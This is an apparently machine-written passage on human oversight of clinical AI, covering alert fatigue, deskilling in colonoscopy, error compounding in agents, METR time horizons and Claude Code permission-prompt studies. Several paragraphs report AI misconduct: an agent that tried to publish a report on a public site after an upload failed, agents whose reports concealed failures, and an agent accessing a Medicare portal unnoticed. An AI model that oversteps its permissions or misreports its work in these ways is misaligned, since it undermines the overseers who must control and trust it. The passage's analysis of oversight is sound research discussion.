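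Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 outpatient medication alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about one alert in four and rightly dismissed slightly more, which helps explain why they got into the habit.

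Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* uses earlier research on alert fatigue to argue that meaningful oversight may weaken as AI outputs become more numerous and more urgent.

As an AI becomes more accurate, a larger share of the warnings about its outputs are false alarms, which makes the warnings harder to take seriously. Suppose that software marks 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly marks 5% of its correct outputs. If the AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, the software marks 40 of them along with about 498 correct outputs. Only about one marked case in thirteen contains an error, and a reviewer would learn this within a day or two.

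A busy doctor can usually get to the next patient fastest by dismissing a drug alert or accepting an AI recommendation. Alert fatigue and automation bias may therefore look like opposite failings, but both can come from taking the quickest option. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests matching human review to risk, so that people might only audit administrative tasks afterward but would check treatment decisions beforehand. This would leave fewer cases to review, though someone would first have to sort them correctly by risk.

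### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator, who had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they don't use, so operators who mostly watch will be out of practice when they have to act. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, which take more skill than usual to handle. The first generation of operators can manage only because they learned the job by hand, and their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

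She concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. If medicine works the same way, a hospital whose AI is nearly always right would have to spend more on keeping its doctors in practice, even as the AI's record made that spending seem less and less necessary.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the work. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from four Polish colonoscopy centers, where doctors use a camera to examine the large bowel, looking for and removing adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

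The centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen in late 2021. They were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

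The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

The researchers list another possible explanation among the study's limitations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have hurried. The researchers couldn't check, because they had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The drop might therefore come from too little time per case, the first problem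 in this section, rather than from a loss of skill.

There are other reasons for caution. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and older patients have far more adenomas, although the drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The two centers with the highest starting rates fell the most, as one would expect if their first figures had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before, 0.063 after). Sánchez adds that seasonal variation is possible, since the study compared only two three-month periods.

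Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues objected to the interpretation in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They argued that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. One way to preserve them, they suggest, is to hold regular sessions with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

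### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in Norway. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last.

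The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. They fell to 36.3% when they worked without it again, which was not significantly different from where they had started after adjusting for differences between patients. The AI made no significant difference to the six experienced doctors at any stage.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a single center in Japan for three years, where half the rooms had AI. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to do well in them. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

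| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19, all experienced | On days when the AI was off | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 13, of whom 6 experienced | After the AI had gone | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Japan | No novices | In rooms without AI | Did not decline |

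Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two European results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be real but temporary. The small numbers in Norway don't rule out a modest loss. Among experienced doctors there, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a decline as large as in Poland, where the ratio was 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths.

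The Polish arrangement is more relevant to oversight because a reviewer normally keeps working with the AI while others rely on her to catch its mistakes. The Japanese doctors also kept working with AI, and their unaided detection held up. The evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy now consists of one worrying result with a serious rival explanation and two results that don't support the deskilling claim.

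*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The two groups of patients appeared well matched, but an undetected difference between them could also explain the gap, since an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp.

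Deskilling would also change how to read trials that found a benefit from AI. In Poland, doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before the AI arrived. Afterwards, it was 25.3% with the AI on and 22.4% without it. A trial that started after the AI arrived would have counted this as a success, even though detection with the AI was no better than before. Comparison with an unaided person, one of the two tests in the first section, can mislead if the AI has already weakened that person's skills. AI has still shown benefits elsewhere. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which compared facilities with and without the AI. Detection rose among doctors of every skill level.

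### The charge that review is symbolic

In 2026, articles in two leading medical journals argued that clinician review often protects patients less than it appears to. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote in The Lancet in June that it works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" (summary and some extracts reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, *Who's really in the loop?*, 2026). They give lack of time as one reason, and consider continuous human oversight unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous numbers of patients.

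Abulibdeh and colleagues' other reasons don't depend on how much time reviewers have. AI can repeat the same unfair treatment across huge numbers of patients. A single reviewer may not notice harm that falls mainly on people in several disadvantaged groups at once, just as one nurse couldn't tell how many sepsis cases an alarm was missing. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and legal liability to move from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the AI.

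A month earlier, David Toro-Tobon and colleagues made a related argument in The BMJ, summarized in *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). They describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, reassure the patient, and accept the legal risk of a delayed cancer diagnosis. They conclude that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and can't see how the software reached its answer.

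The endocrinologist is much more able to catch an error than the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, because she has examined the patient and formed her own opinion. But she may not correct the AI, because agreeing with it is safer for her than disagreeing. More time wouldn't change that, but a different liability rule might. The Cigna doctors would have needed to open the file to catch an error.

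Defenders of clinician review tend to accept much of this criticism and answer that review needs better conditions. Medical Protection (2025), which helps doctors and dentists facing legal claims, bases its framework on clinician sign-off because people bring professional judgment to decisions, though it too discusses the approach's limits. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that names four conditions. The clinician needs to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* has a similar list, and would make developers responsible for documenting the AI's limits and hospitals responsible for monitoring it, while the clinician interprets its output for the individual patient.

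These conditions are useful because a hospital can check some of them. Five people reviewing 10,000 cases a day, for example, clearly don't have enough time. But meeting most of the conditions isn't enough. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had time and were free to reject the AI's advice, but they had a false idea of its accuracy, and most didn't notice that it was failing.

Defenders can also cite the preferences of patients and doctors. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in the gastroenterology review, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said that they should keep final authority over AI recommendations, though physicians have an obvious interest in keeping that authority. These answers matter for consent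 and accountability, but they don't measure how many errors the physicians would catch.

Others would remove the clinician from some decisions. According to eMarketer, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians using AI, and that deskilling will widen the gap. Their argument is consistent with the table of errors above and with the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also questions the need for human involvement, but cautions that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

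Their argument depends on knowing that the AI's error rate is low and staying low. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI went from 90% right to 0% right within 40 recordings, while the participants still classified 58% of the last ten correctly. If a hospital removed its reviewers because the AI made only 50 errors in 10,000 cases, it would need another way to find out if that number rose to 500. Reviewers with 14.4 seconds a case might not notice the increase either.

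## What happens when the AI carries out long tasks itself

In the cases so far, the reviewer judged a single output, such as a renewal, a diagnosis or an insurance denial. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a sequence of actions, such as placing orders or editing records. By the time an agent produces something for a reviewer to read, it may have acted dozens of times.

### A wrong weight at step four

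Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to discharge a patient who will take a blood thinner at home, at a dose that depends on her weight. The agent reads her record, calculates the dose, sends the prescription to the pharmacy, books a blood test, writes to her family doctor and prepares her instructions. When it reads the record, it uses a weight of 80 kg from a clinic visit last year, although a nurse recorded 62 kg this morning.

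If an advisory system made this mistake, a doctor would see the dose and could reject it. The agent repeats the mistake in every later step. The prescription, the letter and the instructions all give the dose for 80 kg, so a doctor who compares them will find they agree. That would normally be a reason to trust them, but all three depend on the same misreading.

Some of the agent's steps are also easier to undo than others. The hospital can cancel the blood test. It can send the family doctor a second letter, though she may already have acted on the first. Nobody can take back a dose that the patient has taken. The AI company Anthropic gives a software example in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When one of its own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the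 attempt. If it had succeeded, deleting the page would not have removed any copies people had already made.

The discharge log would show that the agent read a weight and calculated a dose. It probably wouldn't show that the record held two weights and that the agent should have asked a nurse at that point. A doctor who approves a renewal too quickly at least leaves a timestamped signature, but an agent that goes on to step five when it should have stopped leaves no record that it missed a pause. The agent's own account may not help either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

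The doctor sees a finished discharge and has to decide how much of the work behind it to check. She could read the whole log, but that would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Connecting several agents can make this worse. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on medical systems that work this way. Agents that rarely made things up alone did so at rates approaching 14% in a pipeline, because one agent's errors led the next to invent something.

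If nobody is checking the steps, a problem can go unnoticed for a long time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August.

### One percent, a hundred times

If an agent has a chance q of making an error at each step and a task takes n steps, then:

**chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If an agent has a 1% error rate per step, its probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 63%.

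| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

If a developer makes an agent ten times more reliable at each step, the agent becomes much less likely to make an error on tasks of the same length. But if customers respond by giving it tasks ten times as long, the chance of an error returns to about 63%.

The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. Coding agents often do, by running tests and fixing the code when a test fails. If an agent finds and repairs 80% of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance that at least one error remains after 100 steps falls from 63% to 18%. The discharge agent would have less opportunity to recover, because the hospital's software doesn't report an error when a dose is calculated correctly from the wrong weight.

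The formula also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at any other. The wrong weight breaks this assumption, since one misreading produces several wrong documents. If the agent still averaged one error per 100 steps but errors came in bunches of four, only about 22% of tasks would contain an error, though each of those would contain several. The 63% therefore illustrates how quickly small error rates add up, but an agent's real failure rate could be well below it. The formula also counts all errors equally, including ones that don't matter.

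### Six seconds a request

A hospital could make its agents ask for approval before each important step, which would keep them at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, where a person confirms every action. However, checking the requests properly would take many reviewers. If 100 agents each asked six times an hour, one reviewer would have six seconds for each of the 600 requests, less than half the 14.4 seconds in the earlier example of five people reviewing 10,000 decisions a day. If a proper check takes three minutes, the hospital would need 30 reviewers working without a break, or one for every three or four agents.

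Even three minutes may be too little, because each request depends on the agent's earlier steps. "Send this prescription to the pharmacy?" looks routine when the dose matches the weight on the form. If the agent had chosen the wrong one of two weights, the reviewer would have to go back to that step to catch the mistake, and then check the earlier steps of the next agent, which is working on a different patient.

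The reviewer has the same total time when agents send requests less often. If each agent sends one request an hour, she has 36 seconds per request, but each request now covers six times as much work. She spends less effort switching between patients, but she still has six seconds for each piece of work that used to have its own request.

Requests also arrive unevenly. When ten come at once, nine agents wait for the reviewer while the hospital pays for idle software. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who approves an agent's steps is usually its user rather than a dedicated reviewer, and that user is trying to get their own work done and wants the agent to finish.

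### How long an agent can work

These examples matter more as agents take on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a *time horizon* to measure the length of tasks agents can complete. It gives agents a set of tasks, records how long skilled people need for each one, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

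The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a twelve-hour horizon might take a few hours or less to finish a task that takes a person twelve. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, gives a median of about 45 seconds between human inputs in actual use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

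Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes the horizons in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. The last column below is a rough calculation, not METR's, of what the 80% horizon would be if the agent made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of work, as in the compounding formula. It would then be about 32% of the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if errors simply compounded |
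|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

So an agent that completes half of the twelve-hour tasks still fails one in five tasks that take a person a little over an hour. That is more failures on short tasks than compounding alone would predict. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), but another of METR's results also suggests that compounding doesn't fully explain the failures. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, only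 about one task in 32 would have the same result all six times.

Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. Some tasks require something the agent can't do, even if it tries repeatedly, so a hospital could not make an agent safe just by giving it short tasks.

METR lists several limits on its measurements. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people who set the human times had no background in the particular project, much like a new employee, and someone familiar with the work would often be faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A 99% horizon would interest a hospital more than the 50% figure, but METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more very short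 tasks.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models.

Other researchers have questioned the numbers below that limit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in the human times to the analysis. The estimated rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences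 between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. He blames the use of tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, which leaves out most of what makes work messy.

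METR has changed its tests in the direction its critics wanted. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker on work that needed judgment, such as designing evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful. We can only guess from these results how long an agent could manage a patient's care, and the safer guess is a much shorter time than the software figures suggest.

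### What users do with permission prompts

Software developers have worked alongside agents for longer than clinicians have, and Anthropic has published data on how developers oversee its agent, Claude Code. In its older default mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command that could change something. Anthropic sells the product and published some of this data to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to present the prompts as a weak safeguard.

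Users approve 97% of the prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show that they are careless. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

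The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers with real projects. The drop from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of repetition. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the group that saw the dangerous command late may have included more of them. But a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognize than a wrong weight, and six out of seven testers still approved it.

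Many users have turned the prompts off. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

The Decoder reports that in the February study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

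One possible explanation is habituation, in which people see hundreds of harmless requests, stop reading them, and eventually let the agent act without asking. The experiment with planted commands supports this explanation, which also fits how clinicians come to dismiss drug alerts.

Anthropic interprets the February figures differently. New users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong, so they have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation, because users who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less.

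But only 32% of the interruptions in the February study corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about three turns out of 100. Nobody measured how many turns needed correcting, so those three could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Users with 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

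Both readings could be true. A developer could approve commands without reading them and still notice when the program on her screen looks wrong. That kind of watching catches visible errors, but it wouldn't catch a wrong weight in a tidy letter, and it may come too late for a step that can't be undone.

Users are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan before it starts, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but the gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people can still review critically when they understand the question and care about it. However, a plan can't show what the agent will find along the way. For example, the discharge agent's plan ("calculate the dose from the patient's weight") would have been good.

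The February study also found that people supervised agents less in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of the agents' actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. This may be because complex tasks have too many steps to approve, or because the people who set them are more expert. The compounding formula predicts the most errors in the tasks that people supervised least.

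### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. In their paper, they argue that agents, as companies now design them, damage the abilities that oversight depends on. The evidence for some of their premises is much better than for others.

They first argue that an agent needs oversight while it works. Developers design agents to find their own way through a task, so nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. Reviewing only the final output could miss a harmful step. This seems right for any task with irreversible steps, though it leaves open whether the overseer has to be a person.

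Overseeing an agent in this way is also mentally demanding. A user has to track the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done and which tools it is using, while new information arrives faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise software agents, reports that they use such shortcuts to get around the trade-offs of reviewing agents.

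The next premise is that using AI weakens these abilities. Mitchell and colleagues base this on Bainbridge's ironies of automation, research on deskilling, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the colonoscopy studies disagree on whether doctors lose skill, and writing an essay is different from supervising an agent.

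Anthropic's planted commands show a different problem. Testers who had seen 50 prompts had probably stopped reading, since they can't have forgotten within one session what a dangerous command looks like. The paper's slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", covers both this loss of attention within an hour and the loss of skill over months or years. A hospital could address the first with breaks or fewer prompts, but the second would need regular practice without AI.

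Mitchell and colleagues also argue that companies reward poor oversight. Developers judge agents by speed, accuracy and how much work they complete, and may use people's approvals to train later versions. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident, easy-to-skim summary than one that raises awkward questions. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, training will produce more such summaries, making it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. They don't cite a case in which anyone has measured the whole loop, but they do cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too much, which would be one part of it.

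The first of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. The reply is reasonable, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users is at least some sign of adaptation.

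Better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, would help but not solve the problem. Explanations only help people who still read them critically, and no interface can fix a job in which one person approves requests all day. Experiments on AI explanations in diagnosis support the first point, since clinicians still followed a biased model when its explanations were on screen.

Some people also expect that developers will make agents reliable enough not to need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training on users' preferences can't be the solution if tired users prefer outputs that discourage checking. The expectation may still be harder to dismiss than they suggest. The case for a human overseer depends on how many errors the person catches, and if people really catch around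 one in seven dangerous commands, a modest improvement in the agent could prevent more harm than the overseer does.

### Agents in hospitals

Agents that act alone over many steps were still rare in medicine in late 2025. Between August and December that year, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States, including developers, physicians, researchers and a nurse practitioner. Nearly all said that clinical systems needed continuous human oversight. One doctoral researcher called current systems "0% autonomous" and said a physician was always in the loop.

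The hospitals that did use agents used them mostly for administrative tasks: writing notes, scheduling, billing and asking insurers to authorize treatment in advance. Some systems supported clinical decisions too. One interviewee described an assistant that helps program deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

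Several interviewees doubted that agents were consistent enough to do more. A professor of medicine described asking a system of several agents which clinical trials a particular patient could join. Sometimes it found four and sometimes none.

Interviewees also described why longer tasks are difficult to hand over to an AI agent. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, involves nurses, doctors, administrators, an insurer and whoever is planning the discharge, so an agent that fills in the form has done only part of the job.

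The chief executive of a healthcare AI company warned that if software wrote patients' histories straight into their permanent records without human oversight, terrible mistakes would be certain with enough patients. A wrong entry could mislead a doctor or another AI agent years later. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluations give more weight to errors that stay in the record longer.

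The sample is small, most of the interviewees were researchers or developers, and the interviews ended a month before Utah's Doctronic pilot began. One interviewee didn't think anyone would ever want an agent to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine. Software in the Nolla Health pilot already chooses acne creams for new patients. The task is narrow and has few steps, but "always a physician in the loop" no longer describes every system.

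The second study, *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Few had worked with an agent, so they mostly described what they expected. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers explained agentic AI to them before each interview, so the study can't show what clinicians in general think.

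The clinicians hoped to spend less time on documentation and coordination, and they were more willing to hand over scheduling than decisions involving risk or judgment. But many expected to spend the saved time checking the agent's work. "The work doesn’t really go away," one nurse said. "It just shifts." Mache and colleagues call this *second-order workload*, the work of supervising a system that does the original work. Another nurse expected never to feel finished, because the agent would keep running after her shift.

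Both nurses and physicians assumed that they would still be responsible for what the agent did. A physician said he couldn't tell a patient that the AI had done it. The nurses were more concerned with practical matters, because they would be at the bedside when something went wrong. One nurse gave the German study's clearest description of automation bias, saying that people stop questioning a system because it usually works.

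### From coding to medicine

The evidence from coding is better than the clinical evidence because there is much more of it. In a February study by Anthropic, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But there are good reasons to think the numbers would be different in a hospital.

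Developers can usually undo an agent's changes because they keep earlier versions of their code, and automatic tests catch many errors within minutes. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment was wrong, and sometimes can't reverse it. A developer who approves a bad command often damages her own project, while a doctor who approves a bad order harms a patient and may face a lawsuit. These consequences could make doctors more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but could also make them approve whatever is easiest to defend, as with the endocrinologist who was safer agreeing with the AI than overriding it.

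The time horizons apply least well to medicine. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Clinical work also depends on information that isn't in the record, such as how a patient looks, and much of it has no answer that a computer could score.

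The limit on review time carries over best from software to medicine. A hospital with 100 agents has the same six seconds to review each request as a software company, unless it hires more reviewers or lets the agents ask for approval less often. The tendency to approve requests without reading them probably carries over too, because clinicians already behave in a similar way with drug alerts.

The two interview studies record how clinicians expect to oversee agents, but they didn't measure how often clinicians catch an agent's mistakes. Researchers could test this with an experiment like Anthropic's, by planting a clearly wrong order among an agent's requests in a simulated ward and counting how many clinicians refuse it early and late in a shift.

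## Systems that hand a case back to a clinician

A hospital can let an AI system decide the cases where its confidence is high and send only the rest to a clinician. *Abstention* means that the system withholds an answer. *Deferral* means that it also hands the case to a person, who decides. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides without handing them over. Doctronic's system escalated 28% of its cases in Utah, so its coverage would be 72% if nobody reviewed the other cases.

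Developers use deferral as a substitute for a doctor's hesitation over a single decision. Deferral saves work only if the software can identify the doubtful cases, and it prevents errors only if the clinician does better on those cases than the software would have.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the classic rule for handing over in 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and handing a case over costs d, a smaller amount in the same units. If the AI gives its most likely answer a probability of p, its chance of being wrong is 1 − p. It should hand the case over when

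**1 − p > d**

If d is 0.1, handing over a case counts as a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis. An AI that gives pneumonia a probability of 93% should answer, because its 7% chance of being wrong is below 10%. If it gives pneumonia 60% and tuberculosis 30%, it should hand the case over, because a diagnosis of pneumonia would have a 40% chance of being wrong.

This version treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If calling a tuberculous lung normal does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, and an AI gives "normal" 95% and tuberculosis 5%, then answering "normal" carries an expected penalty of 0.05 × 20 = 1, ten times the penalty for handing over. Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overconfidence*, propose a similar adjustment, in which an AI would seek more information as cases become more unusual and defer more readily as the stakes rise. Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated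 Human Oversight*, adds ethical checks to the triggers for escalation. Neither paper tests its proposal on patients or data.

Chow's rule also needs the AI's probabilities to match how often it is right. If an overconfident model reports 95% on answers that are right 80% of the time, then with d at 0.1 it will give all of those answers, although one in five is wrong. An underconfident model hands the clinician cases that it would have got right.

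Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, trained two versions of a medical model. One wrote its answers as text, and the other gave a probability to every option on a list. The two were about equally accurate, except that the text version was better at counting cells. In three of the four kinds of task, the probability version scored lower on a measure of miscalibration, by a factor of 9 to 126. Some of that gain may come from the more detailed training it received. Each test used 200 cases or fewer.

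### A thousand cases

Let C be the coverage, r the AI's error rate on the cases it answers, and h the clinicians' error rate on the cases it hands over. For N cases:

**errors = N[Cr + (1 − C)h]**

Suppose an AI working alone gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. With deferral, it answers 800 of the cases, gets 24 of those wrong, and hands the other 200 to clinicians. Without AI, the same clinicians would get 80 of the 1,000 cases wrong.

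| Arrangement | AI's errors | Clinicians' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI hands over 200 doubtful cases; clinicians err on 15% | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| AI hands over 200 doubtful cases; clinicians err on 35% | 24 | 70 | 94 |
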